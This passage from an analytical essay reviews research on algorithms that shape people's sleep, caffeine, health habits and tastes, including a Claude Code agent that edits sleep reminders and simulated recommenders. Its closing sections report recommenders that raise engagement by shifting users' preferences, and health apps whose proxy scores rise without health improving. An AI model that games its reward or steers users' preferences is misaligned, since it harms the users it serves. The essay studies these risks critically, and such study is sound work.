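Some of the reported improvements of 36% to 94% are small in absolute terms. The 94% is a gain of 17 milliseconds on the evening shift, and the 50% for the morning shift is a gain of 4 milliseconds. The first and last rows matter more, because in those cases the tool removed hours of impairment comparable to drinking, with no extra caffeine. However, the same model was used to choose the schedules and to evaluate them, so the algorithm could hardly have scored worse than a fixed rule.

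The first row also shows that a daily cap on caffeine can be flexible. Its 800 milligrams are twice the tool's default daily limit, and the predicted reaction times still missed the target for most of the 13 hours. When the tool cannot reach a target, Reifman and colleagues suggest that the user may raise the caffeine limit. Whoever most wants the result can therefore relax the daily limit, though the designers' limit on caffeine in the blood stays fixed.

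### What happened when people took the doses

Vital-Lopez, Doty and colleagues (2023), in *2B-Alert App 2.0*, tested a personalized caffeine app on 21 people who stayed awake for 62 hours. During the first 36 hours, the app used each person's vigilance tests to estimate how badly sleep loss affected them. The aim was then to keep their mean reaction time at 270 milliseconds for six hours, starting at hour 44, with as little caffeine as possible. The app recommended none to five people, 100 to 400 milligrams to eleven, and 500 to 800 milligrams to the other five. Participants met the target about 80% of the time, regardless of dose.

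This is much better evidence than a simulation, and it shows the value of aiming for the least caffeine possible. A quarter of the participants took none, whereas a fixed rule would have given caffeine to all of them. But a registry entry on trials.co lists a single group, so nobody knows how the same people would have done on the standard doses. The University of Arizona's *Caffeine Optimization Versus Standard Caffeine Dosage*, a trial planned for 180 people, is designed to make that comparison and to test whether the personalized doses disturb sleep afterwards. It was still recruiting in November 2025.

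The 2022 web tool ignores caffeine's effect on later sleep. The user types in the sleep schedule, so in the model she sleeps from one to six however much coffee she has had. *Caffeine can disrupt your sleep* (Dolan, 2024) reports a study in which 100 milligrams had no significant effect on sleep four hours later, while 400 milligrams disrupted sleep even when people took it 12 hours before bed. Someone who works until eleven and goes to bed at one has little room for either dose. The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research's *Caffeine and Performance Fact Sheet* advises against caffeine in the six hours before bedtime where possible. Reifman and colleagues say that a future version of the tool could forbid caffeine at certain hours.

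Waking hours outside the chosen period don't count either. Reifman and colleagues found that their tool sometimes raised alertness in the selected hours by lowering it in others, as in the evening shift, which has the most impressive percentage in the table. The loss didn't hurt the algorithm's score, because the user had said that only the hours from three to eleven mattered.

On the website, the person who drinks the coffee also chooses those hours, but in the Army someone else may choose them. WRAIR's *2B-Alert for Operational Fatigue Management* says the tool is expected to help commanders "plan, monitor, and direct" their forces' operations. A soldier can see the dose and knows what it is for, but may have had no say in the target. *Army-developed fatigue management app offers customized caffeine advice to maintain alertness* describes a civilian version, PeakAlert, for medical residents,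 airline pilots and truck drivers, among others. These people also work hours that someone else sets. According to the same article, about 40% of active-duty personnel regularly sleep less than five hours a night, and for them more sleep would be the obvious remedy.

### Moving the sleep and moving the work

Later algorithms from the same line of research can also change the sleep schedule. *Optimal sleep and work schedules to maximize alertness* (2021) searches many possible schedules. It extends the Unified Model of Performance to estimate how long a person would take to fall asleep at a given hour and how long they would stay asleep. This lets the algorithm reject schedules a person could not follow, such as a full night's sleep starting at six in the evening. It scores schedules mainly on impairment during working hours, but gives some weight to the rest of the day.

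In simulations of four earlier experiments, the algorithm changed when the simulated workers slept but not how much. Their predicted impairment at work fell by 29% on average. In one of the four, the algorithm could also move working hours during a recovery period after many short nights. They returned to normal two days sooner than on a nine-to-five schedule.

This second result deserves more attention than the size of its effect suggests, because the algorithm can change working hours to suit the worker, whereas the caffeine tool only helps the worker cope with fixed hours. Changing someone's hours is still a person lever, since it changes their day, but it is less demanding on their body than a stimulant. If the woman's assistant can see her calendar, it has a similar choice: it could move a morning meeting so that she can sleep until eight, or leave the meeting where it is and recommend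 coffee.

*When to sleep and consume caffeine to boost alertness* (Vital-Lopez, Doty and Reifman, 2024) combined the two approaches by having one algorithm choose sleep and caffeine together. Across four earlier studies, its recommendations cut predicted impairment by an average of 63%, 24 percentage points more than the Army's caffeine guidelines. This too is a comparison between predictions.

### Light as a lever

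Tao and colleagues treat the alertness of shift workers as a control problem. Their controller sets how bright the light is at each moment, between 0 and 150 lux (ordinary indoor lighting), and when the worker goes to bed and gets up. The model tracks her body clock, her eyes' response to light, her sleep pressure H and whether she is asleep.

Sleep pressure has an upper threshold, H⁺, that moves with the body clock. When H reaches it, the worker falls asleep unless something keeps her up. Alertness while awake is the distance below that threshold, and in the first of their two problems the controller maximizes its total over the working hours:

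∫ (H⁺ − H) dt, taken over the shifts only.

The algorithm starts from a workable schedule and simulates it forward. Then it works backward to calculate how much a small change in the light or in a bedtime would change the total. It adjusts each one slightly in the direction that improves the total, and repeats until the schedule stops changing. This is gradient descent, which also underlies the training of neural networks. It can settle on a schedule that is better than similar ones but not the best possible, so the result can depend on the starting schedule.

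For three night shifts from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., the best schedule without advance preparation included a 42-minute nap before the first shift and naps of more than two hours before the other two. Average alertness was −1.37 with the naps and −1.45 without them. A negative average means that, on average, the worker was awake past the point when she would normally have fallen asleep.

Tao and colleagues gave the controller 1 to 13 days to prepare the worker for her shifts. Her alertness on the shifts rose with longer preparation until it levelled off at 13 days, when her body clock had fully adapted to working at night and the naps were unnecessary. The controller would therefore rearrange her sleep and lighting for nearly two weeks to improve her alertness during three shifts totalling 24 hours. When the schedule calls for darkness while she is awake, she has to wear goggles that block part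 of the blue light.

Nothing in the score discourages this. The days of preparation count only for their effect on the shifts, and the horizon ends with the last shift, at seven in the morning. It excludes the drive home and the days afterward, when the worker's body clock is still set for the night. The fixed end date has the same effect here as it had on the assistant whose reward stopped on Friday.

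The second problem includes alertness in all waking hours and extends the horizon beyond the last shift. For a simulated person with no night work, five days of optimization raised the total from 89.28 to 89.56, or about 0.3%. Such a controller can do almost nothing to improve alertness in people who sleep when they are tired and keep regular hours. For a person with three night shifts, the total rose from −2.3 to 27.6, mostly because the controller delayed the body clock by about three hours. Tao and colleagues checked their model against published data from volunteers, including some who stayed awake for 60 hours, but they tested the schedules only in simulation.

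### What the schedules hold fixed

Tao and colleagues limit what the controller may do to the worker. She may stay up no more than two hours past the point at which she would fall asleep, and get up no more than two hours before she would wake naturally. These "comfort constraints" do not apply during shifts. Shift times come from the user's demands, and the controller may not change them. The large gains in the simulation therefore come from repairing harm caused by the work schedule, and the controller has no way to recommend a better schedule.

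Comfort in this sense also depends only on sleep pressure. The model has no term for a child who comes home at three, a partner who sleeps in the same room, or dinner with friends. A worker who adapts fully to nights over 13 days will be awake when her family is asleep, and the equations do not penalize this. The 2021 algorithm's test of physiological feasibility has the same gap, since a parent may be unable to nap at five in the afternoon even if her body would allow it. If the software allows it, the user can partly work around this by entering hours when she refuses to sleep, but then she has to foresee every conflict herself.

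When software controls a rota or a shared calendar, improving one person's schedule can worsen someone else's. A hospital needs someone on the ward at four in the morning, so if an algorithm moves one nurse's shifts to suit her body clock, a colleague may get the worse hours. An assistant that clears the woman's mornings for writing has to move her meetings, and it might move them to a colleague's only free evening. A schedule can therefore look better than it is unless its score covers everyone whose day it changes.

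### Sleep restriction as a feedback rule

Sleep restriction therapy also sets someone's timetable, but the schedule responds to how well they are sleeping. Miller, Kyle and colleagues (2015), in *Physiological Markers of Arousal Change with Psychological Treatment for Insomnia*, set out the rule precisely. The therapist and patient fix a time for getting up that suits the patient's day, and the therapist works out the earliest time for going to bed. Each week, the therapist calculates the patient's sleep efficiency and changes the time in bed:

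- 90% or more: add 15 minutes
- 85% to 89%: leave it as it is
- below 85%: take away 15 minutes, but never go below five hours

A patient who gets up at half past six with a sleep window of five and a half hours may go to bed at one. If she sleeps five of those hours, her efficiency is 91%, and the next week she may go to bed at a quarter to one. If she still sleeps five hours, her efficiency is 87% and the window stays the same. At fifteen minutes a week, she needs at least six weeks to get from five and a half hours in bed to seven.

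The floor on time in bed is needed because sleep efficiency is the share of that time spent asleep, which is most easily raised by cutting time in bed. Someone who sleeps five and a half hours out of eight and a half has an efficiency of 65%, and cutting her time in bed will raise that figure even if she sleeps no better. A system rewarded only for efficiency would be rewarded for continuing to cut it. As a further safeguard, Miller and colleagues' therapist allowed a nap of up to 20 minutes to counter extreme sleepiness.

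Eight of the eleven patients completed the treatment. Their average insomnia severity score fell from 18.1 to 8.4, and they spent far less of the night lying awake. They clearly felt better, but they slept less for at least five weeks. Wrist monitors recorded 422 minutes of sleep a night before treatment, 336 in the first week and 369 in the fifth. During a night in the laboratory at the end of treatment, they slept about 40 minutes longer than before it, but with so few patients the difference could be due to chance. The study had no control group.

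Larger studies differ on how much this affects people during the day. In *Analysis of the correlation between the degree of sleepiness and the therapeutic effect of digital treatment*, Che, Song and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 2,271 patients of a sleep clinic in Hangzhou. The patients used an app that set their bedtimes, though they could also agree bedtimes with a doctor. Every few weeks they rated how likely they were to doze off in eight everyday situations. Average sleepiness peaked in week 2, returned to its starting level by week 12 and was below it by week 16. In week 2, 625 of the 1,333 patients with full data (47%) were sleepier than before treatment.

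Zhang and Khatami (2026), in *Heterogeneous daily vigilance responses during supervised in-lab CBT‐I in insomnia*, found no such rise. They analysed the records of 56 patients who completed a two-week programme at a Swiss clinic, which allowed them five to six hours of sleep a night. The patients rated their sleepiness daily and took a vigilance test each afternoon for ten working days. Neither measure changed systematically, while the patients' ratings of their sleep improved.

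The difference in length does not explain the conflict, because the Swiss programme ended at about the time when sleepiness peaked in Hangzhou. Zhang and Khatami suspect that patients at home follow the schedule less carefully, which may distort the results of home studies. Patients at a clinic also have no commute and no children to get up for. Neither study had a control group, and the two used different measures. The Swiss average stayed flat, but vigilance declined in 26 patients and improved in 19. An algorithm that checked only the average would have found nothing to correct, even though almost half its patients were getting slower.

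Che and colleagues regard early sleepiness as an adaptation rather than an adverse effect, and they found that it predicted success. By week 16, scores for poor sleep had fallen by 40% among patients who were sleepier in week 2, compared with 30% among the rest. One plausible reason is that patients who kept to the schedule became both sleepier and better. A system that learned its reward from such records might come to value sleepiness in itself, much as Marklund and colleagues' imagined therapist came to value short abstentions. Early sleepiness can also harm patients, for example by making them fall asleep at the wheel, even if it predicts better scores in week 16.

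*Effect of high-risk sleep apnea on treatment-response* (Sweetman, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 62 adults with insomnia repeatedly rated their sleepiness and alertness during a five-session digital programme. Depending on these ratings, the programme's algorithms could restrict time in bed, reduce it more gently, make it more regular or extend it. Sleepiness did not rise significantly during any session, and by week 16 it was lower than at the start. Insomnia improved substantially. However, only about two thirds of the participants finished all five sessions, and the analysis pooled people who had started at different times, without an untreated group for comparison.

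Sweetman and colleagues also protected people by excluding from the trial shift workers, people who drove for a living, anyone who was already very sleepy and anyone who had had a road accident because of sleepiness. Their reassuring result is therefore weak evidence about nurses on nights or truck drivers, and other designers are writing algorithms that adjust sleep and caffeine for these groups.

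## Prompts and routines in health apps

Sleep scientists can estimate how alert a person will be after a five-hour night, but no equation predicts whether she will go for a walk because her phone suggested it, so apps that try to change habits have to find out by trying. Many of these apps are just-in-time adaptive interventions, programs that use current data about a person to decide whether, when and how to prompt them.

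A prompt in a health app is a mild way of changing a person. The user can see it and ignore it, and she usually installed the app because she wanted to change. These apps are therefore useful for studying what can go wrong when the person has agreed to the goal.

### The six parts

*Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (Sahu, Sneh and colleagues, 2025) lists six parts of such a program. The table shows these parts in Oralytics, an app that works with a Bluetooth toothbrush and is meant for people at risk of dental disease, and in an invented app for the woman with the report.

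| Part | Oralytics | An app for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term goal | healthy teeth | a good report by Friday |
| Near-term measure | seconds of good brushing | words written in the next hour |
| Decision points | twice a day | every hour from nine to six |
| Data about the person | time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, whether she opened the app yesterday | words written so far, calendar |
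| Available prompts | a message or nothing | a message or nothing |
| Decision rule | a formula that the app updates every week | send a message if she has no meeting and has written nothing for an hour |

Designers use a near-term measure because a cavity can take years to develop, which is too long to wait to learn whether one day's message helped. The program tries to improve that measure because the designers believe that doing so leads to the goal.

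Most decision rules are as simple as the one in the last column. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) cites a review of 38 such programs for physical health. The programs mostly used if-then rules, such as sending a prompt after 20 minutes of sitting. Anyone can read a rule like that and see why a message arrived, but the rule stays the same when the user's routine changes.

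Oralytics learns its rule for sending messages about toothbrushing. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes messages about winning a gift for oneself or a favourite charity, feedback on past brushing, and educational information. The algorithm decides only whether to send a message. Frightening people about their gums is not one of its options, so it cannot learn whether that would work better.

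### Randomizing the same person 140 times

In an ordinary trial, researchers assign each person once, to the app or to something else. This can show whether the whole app works, but not whether a message on a Tuesday evening helped. In a micro-randomized trial, researchers assign each person again at every decision point, so they can compare the occasions when people got a message with similar occasions when they did not.

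*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Oralytics did this. In the trial, 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles each took part for 70 days, with two decisions a day for each patient, or about 11,000 in all. Researchers have also run a clinical trial of the learning algorithm in HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, according to *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025).

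Oralytics decides whether to send a prompt using a form of Thompson sampling, which estimates how much a prompt helps in each situation and how uncertain that estimate is. The probability of sending a prompt isn't fixed at 50%, but rises with the likelihood that the prompt would help. Every Sunday morning the algorithm updates its estimates using everyone's data. Some randomness remains throughout, so the app keeps experimenting while it treats people.

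Trials of this kind can measure how a message affects the next brushing session, but they measure slow effects less well, such as users learning to swipe messages away. They also cannot show the overall effect of the toothbrush and app, because every participant has both.

### Putting a price on annoyance

Oralytics' designers had to deal with the slow effects in the reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define it in two steps:

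Q = min(B − P, 180)

R = Q − C

B is how many seconds the person brushes, P is how many of those seconds she presses too hard, and Q is the quality of the brushing. The ceiling of 180 keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long. C is the cost of a prompt, and it is zero if the app sends none. If the app does send one, C has two parts:

- ξ₁, if she has recently averaged more than 111 seconds and received prompts at more than about half of the decision points
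- ξ₂, if she has received prompts at more than about 80% of them, however well she brushes

Both averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent days. Trella and colleagues planned to set ξ₁ and ξ₂ at 100 seconds each. Suppose a woman has been averaging 120 seconds of brushing and getting prompts 60% of the time. Another prompt would subtract 100 from the reward, so it would be worth sending only if it lengthened her brushing by more than 100 seconds. On a typical day the ceiling leaves room for only 60 more, so an algorithm that had learned this reward accurately would not prompt her.

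The cost is necessary because the algorithm counts only the immediate reward. A system that planned ahead would send a prompt when

E[Q | prompt] − E[Q | no prompt] > E[V* | no prompt] − E[V* | prompt],

where V* is the value of the situation that follows. The left side is the extra brushing now, and the right side is the brushing lost later because the person is tired of messages. Estimating the right side takes a lot of data. Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, point out that these studies often have fewer than ten decision points a day and at most a few hundred participants. With so little data, simple learners tend to beat systems that plan. The designers of Oralytics therefore replaced the right side with C, which they call a "crude proxy".

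The researchers tested penalties of different sizes on simulated users, and a penalty of zero did worst in every comparison. The simulation drew on records of 13 people who had never received a message, so the researchers had to assume how users respond to messages and tire of them. They made the simulated users less responsive under exactly the conditions that C penalizes. The test therefore shows that the penalty helps if people tire of prompts in this way, but not whether they do.

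Annoyance also counts only because it might reduce brushing later. If a woman hates the messages but brushes well anyway, her hatred adds nothing to the fixed penalty, just as the report-writer's dread did not count against her assistant. Oralytics can do little damage this way because it can only send harmless messages, at most twice a day. The same formula would be much less reassuring in an assistant that could write its own messages and send them at any hour.

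### What Oralytics learned

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, and 72 participants had usable data. Trella and colleagues looked for situations in which the algorithm seemed to have learned whether prompts help. They then simulated the trial 500 times, with prompts that had no effect in the situation being tested, to see how often the same pattern would appear by chance.

Two of the highlighted lessons held up. Prompts helped in the evening for people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They did not help in the morning for people who were already brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A third lesson, that prompts also help poor brushers in the morning, had looked increasingly convincing as the trial went on, but chance alone produced much the same pattern in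 the simulations.

The app learned one rule for everybody, because 140 decisions are too few to learn much about one person. In simulations based on the trial, the shared rule produced an average of 69.7 seconds of good brushing, compared with 69.4 with a separate rule for each participant. Trella and colleagues left the main analysis of the health results to other work, so these findings don't show whether anyone's teeth improved.

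Many of the messages also came too late. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) re-examined the records of 69 participants. The app had timed its messages using the brushing times that participants gave at the start. In 47.6% of the 1,808 mornings or evenings with both a message and a brushing session, the person had brushed before the message arrived. A learning algorithm might learn from such data that messages don't work, when the problem is their timing.

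Gullapalli and colleagues propose predicting each person's brushing time from past sessions and sending the message earlier, with a wider margin when the prediction is uncertain. They count a session as covered if the scheduled message time falls within a set number of hours before it. On the old data, their best method raised coverage from 43% to 54% with a three-hour limit, and from 53% to 71% with a five-hour limit. A randomized trial now uses the new timing, and its early results agree with these.

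Coverage is a sensible measure of timing, but it includes only the mornings and evenings when people brushed. The toothbrush recorded nothing on about 44% of all mornings and evenings, and those are the times when a reminder could do the most good. Coverage would also be a poor reward, because a system could raise it by getting people to brush at the same minute every day. That would make reminders easier to time, but it is doubtful that it would benefit people's teeth.

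### A diabetes app against human coaches

Unlike Oralytics, a research project with one kind of prompt, the commercial diabetes-prevention app Sweetch uses many methods at once. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes and overweight or obesity to either Sweetch or human coaching for a year. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) calls this the first phase III randomized trial to show that such an app can match human-led programs.

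Participants met the combined outcome if they did at least one of three things by the end of the year and their blood sugar stayed below the diabetic range:

- lost at least 5% of their weight
- lost at least 4% and averaged at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week
- lowered their haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, by at least 0.2 percentage points

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group succeeded. The difference was −0.2 percentage points, with a one-sided 95% confidence limit of −8.2.

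The trial tested for non-inferiority, which means it aimed to rule out that the new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), set the margin at 15 percentage points. This is generous when only about 32% of people succeed with a coach, since an app that helped 17% would have been on the borderline. The actual result was much better than the margin required, but it is still compatible with an app that helps about a quarter fewer people than coaching does. The trial also had no untreated group, and some people's weight or blood sugar would have improved enough without any program.

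*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63.9% of participants completed the app program and 50.3% completed the coached one. The higher completion rate did not lead to better health. The protocol also defined completion differently for the two groups. People with a coach had to attend at least eight sessions in the first six months, whereas people with the app had to use it in at least eight different weeks. Both groups had to remain involved for at least nine months. Using an app during a week takes less effort than attending a class, so some of the gap may come from the definition.

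None of this shows which part of the program caused the result. Sweetch came with a wireless scale and offered activity and weight tracking, lessons, challenges, competitions and a leaderboard. It also sent notifications, which it tailored using reinforcement learning and data that included the user's location, calendar, steps and sleep. The researchers randomized people once, to the whole package, so the result would look the same even if the scale had caused all of it. The manufacturer also updated the app during the trial, so people did not all use the same version.

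A year later, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up analysis of 151 people from the app group, *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*. The median person opened the app on 98 of about 330 days. The third who used it most had 2.6 times the odds of meeting the combined outcome compared with the third who used it least, though the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 6.0. Heavy users were no more likely to reach the activity target.

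Lalani and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that using the app makes people healthier. Motivated people may both open the app and lose weight, and people who are losing weight may enjoy opening it to see their progress. The count of openings also misses anyone who read a notification and went for a walk without opening the app.

The users' opinions are more revealing. Of the 128 who answered a survey, half agreed that the scale had helped them reach their goals, and 47% said so of weight tracking. Only 29% said so of the notifications, and slightly more disagreed that these had helped. The notifications used more AI than any other part of the app but were among the less popular parts. People can be wrong about what helps them, but Ekwunife and colleagues report a similar result from India, where messages personalized by an AI system did no better than fixed messages for body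 mass index or physical activity. That study did not assign people at random. A micro-randomized trial of Sweetch's notifications would be a better test, and the app already has what it needs to run one.

Patients may lose something even when an AI coach gets the same results as a human one. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* describes a follow-up study in which patients continued to value human contact. A human coach is also somebody to talk to, which the combined outcome doesn't measure.

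### An agent that edits a man's reminders

Oralytics and Sweetch use algorithms built for a single purpose. Rezaee and Boccagno instead gave the job to Claude Code, a general AI agent. It ran inside Home Assistant, open-source software for controlling lights, thermostats and other home devices. Rezaee was the only user.

He began by entering a goal for his sleep. From then on, Home Assistant started the agent on a schedule, and each run followed the same steps:

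- read the past 30 days of data on his sleep, steps, phone use, television and bedtime routine
- look for patterns related to the sleep goal, and check whether there was enough data to trust them
- review the reminders already in place
- add, change, keep or remove reminders, with no more than three a day
- save a record of the data, the decision and the reasons for it

The instructions were in a plain text file that Rezaee could read and edit. Home Assistant then sent the reminders to his phone.

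The agent ran eight times between 14 and 20 August 2026. In the first three runs it found no clear pattern and changed nothing. On 16 August it found that days with fewer steps tended to go with shorter sleep, and it added a reminder to take an afternoon walk. In the last four runs it kept the reminder, noting that too little time had passed to judge the effect. Rezaee and Boccagno tested whether the system would run and keep proper records, which it did, but not whether the user slept better.

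The reasoning behind the walk is weak. Fewer steps may lead to shorter sleep, but a short night can also leave a man too tired to walk much, and a busy day at a desk can reduce both. The pattern could also be luck. If the agent compares ten independent habits with sleep, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of showing a convincing pattern by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In Oralytics, a convincing lesson drawn from 72 people's data turned out to be luck, and the agent had only 30 days of data from one man.

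A walk is harmless to recommend even on weak evidence, and Rezaee and Boccagno cite a review of 66 studies that links regular exercise with better sleep. The agent could also easily have tested its idea by sending the reminder on a random half of afternoons for a couple of months, which would have given him a small micro-randomized trial of his own.

The written list did restrict the agent to phone reminders and limit how many it could send. It also named the data to read and required a record that made the walk easy to trace back to a correlation. If the woman's assistant had worked under such a list, it could not have dimmed her lights or declined her dinners.

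But the list left the choice of habit to the agent. Rezaee asked for help with sleep and got a reminder about walking, and the same procedure could have produced one about wine, television or seeing friends on weeknights. The agent also chose the wording, and under a cap of three a day, "Time for a walk?" and "Another bad night will ruin tomorrow" count the same. It also had to judge how much evidence it needed before acting. This agent was cautious in seven runs out of eight, but another model given the same file might have acted on the first day.

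The cap was never really tested, because the agent did the checking and never had more than one reminder active. Home Assistant's automations can operate lights and speakers as well as send notifications, and Rezaee and Boccagno suggest lights and speakers as future ways to deliver support. If the cap is only a sentence in a text file, it depends on the agent following it, so software that rejected a fourth reminder would be safer.

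Karine and Marlin give a language model a much narrower job. In their design, a simple learning algorithm proposes a message encouraging the user to walk, and the language model reads what the user has written about how she is doing. If she has twisted her ankle or has no time, it can cancel the message, but it cannot write or send one. The user can therefore influence the app in her own words, and the language model's mistakes can only lead to fewer messages. The method improved results in simulations where users were sometimes unable to walk, but another language model wrote the users' descriptions, and real people may not bother to describe how they are every morning.

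### When the score rises and health does not

Every measure in these studies is a proxy, and the designers of Oralytics anticipated some ways theirs could fail. They capped the brushing time and subtracted the seconds of excessive pressure. They also considered measuring how evenly people brush the four parts of the mouth, but left this out because the sensor had recorded it in only about 82% of sessions. A person can therefore get the maximum score by brushing the same few teeth for three minutes.

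Sahu and colleagues used a measure even further from health. For two weeks, their app sent 70 students hourly notifications suggesting small well-being tasks, such as neck rolls or calling a loved one, and asked, "Will you perform the given task at this moment?" The algorithm learned from the answers. The researchers had told the students they did not need to do the tasks, and nobody checked whether they did. The average reward rose above its baseline, which shows that the app got better at proposing tasks students would agree to, but tasks that are easy to agree to may also help the least.

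Steps and app openings have the same weakness. A walking app can reward a man for pacing around his kitchen at eleven at night when he would be better off sleeping. An app that learns from openings can score better by making people check it more often, and Lalani and colleagues' figures would then look like evidence that the checking was good for them. An app's own dashboard does not protect against this problem. The diabetes trial avoided it by measuring results separately from the app. Research staff weighed the participants, and wrist monitors recorded their activity.

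Tracking can also do harm directly. Sleep clinicians use the term "orthosomnia" for an anxious preoccupation with perfect sleep-tracker scores, which can keep people awake. Descriptions of individual patients show that this happens but are weak evidence of how common it is.

Trials of health apps are poorly suited to finding out whether tracking distresses some users. Abusamaan and colleagues excluded anyone with a diagnosed eating disorder, which was clearly right for a program built around weight loss and a scale. But this means the trial cannot show how the scale would affect those people, and a commercial app may reach them without any screening. The protocol included a five-question well-being index at the start, at six months and at a year, and more studies should do the same. Still, a few people can do badly without changing the average much, and people who find tracking distressing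 are likely to stop using the app. Sweetch's users were surveyed about its features only at the end of their year in the trial, when some of those people may already have left.

An agent that adjusts reminders could make such harm worse without any error in its code. Suppose a man starts worrying about his sleep score and sleeps less because of it. The agent detects the shorter nights and adds a reminder to wind down, which gives him another reason to think about his sleep. He sleeps even less the next night, and the agent can still send two more reminders. It could not identify the reminders as the cause from a record of steps, screen time and hours asleep. To find out, it would have to stop sending them for a while or ask him.

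## Recommender systems that shift tastes, attention and time

A reminder app starts from a goal its user has typed in, whereas a recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos or songs a person sees next, mostly starts from what she did before. It predicts how she will respond to each available item, puts the most promising ones at the top, and records whether she clicks, watches or scrolls past. Her response changes the next ranking. The items may also change her slightly, and so change how she responds next time.

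*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes preference and behaviour as causes of each other, since people do what they like and also come to like what they have been doing. This makes usage logs hard to interpret. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that when someone keeps choosing the same kind of content, the choice may reflect an old preference, the effect of earlier exposure, or both.

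A recommender's score can rise because the user's tastes become easier to predict. If she clicks equally often on cookery and football, a system that guesses her next click will be right half the time. If she comes to choose football nine times in ten, the system will be right 90% of the time without having improved. The score can also rise because she opens the app more habitually, or because she stays longer each time and takes the extra minutes from work, company or sleep. These effects can occur separately, so a user whose tastes never change may still watch videos until one in the morning.

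### Three simulated audiences

Three groups of researchers tested whether a recommender would learn to change tastes by using simulations, in which they could set how people change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender's inputs are its users, so it can cause this shift by changing what they like or by driving some of them away.

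Their simulated news service has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step runs as follows:

- a user arrives, and loyal types arrive more often
- the recommender, a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, puts one article at the top
- the user clicks on an article according to her type's interests
- her type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article
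- her type's interest in the topic of the top article goes up

Write g for the loyalty of the user's type and W for its interest in the topic at the top. The last two rules are then

g ← g + 0.03 W

W ← W + 0.003,

after which the simulation rescales the type's interests, so that a gain in one topic comes at the expense of others. Nobody in this world gets bored of a subject.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their rules make users change "by construction". To test whether the training method affects how much users change, they compared ordinary training with population-based training. The latter runs 20 recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Neither method rewards a recommender for changing users. But if a recommender's earlier choices have made its users more predictable, it scores as more accurate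 at the next comparison and is less likely to be replaced. With this selection, accuracy rose faster, the audience changed faster, and users' interests moved further from where they began. At equal accuracy, selection produced extra shift only among recommenders that were right more than about 60% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues ran a simpler test in which an agent plays a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent rewarded only for the current round should never cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did. Under population-based training, which keeps copies of the best-performing agents, large populations often cooperated. This routine step, like retraining a predictor on its own data, can therefore lead a recommender rewarded only for the next click to act for longer-term gains.

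Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the recommenders between separate audiences, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) later used that simulation to test a different remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that people adapt their preferences to the content available to them. In its simulation, a user's preferences are a direction, like a compass bearing, and she gets more from items that point the same way. She shifts her preferences towards ones that the content she expects to see would satisfy, while giving some weight to what she likes now. All users start near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose less randomly when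 their preferences were near either of two other bearings, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving them there.

To detect such shifts, Carroll and colleagues also score the chosen items by preferences the user might have had otherwise. As substitutes for these, they use her preferences at the start and what they call her "natural" preferences, which she would develop if the service recommended things at random. In the table, the penalized recommenders' reward weighted all three scores equally. The short-sighted recommenders considered only the next step.

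| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by initial preferences | Score by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without the penalty produced the most engagement, but the items it recommended were worth about nothing by the users' original preferences. Adding the penalty corrected most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it might be significant for a company that sells advertising.

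These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which no real platform can observe. The researchers therefore trained a model on 7,500 records of past interactions to estimate how users would change. It ranked the long-horizon recommenders correctly but overrated the unpenalized one, scoring it 1.28 instead of the true −0.08 by initial preferences, and 2.05 instead of −1.09 by "natural" preferences. A developer relying on the model would have underestimated the problem. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

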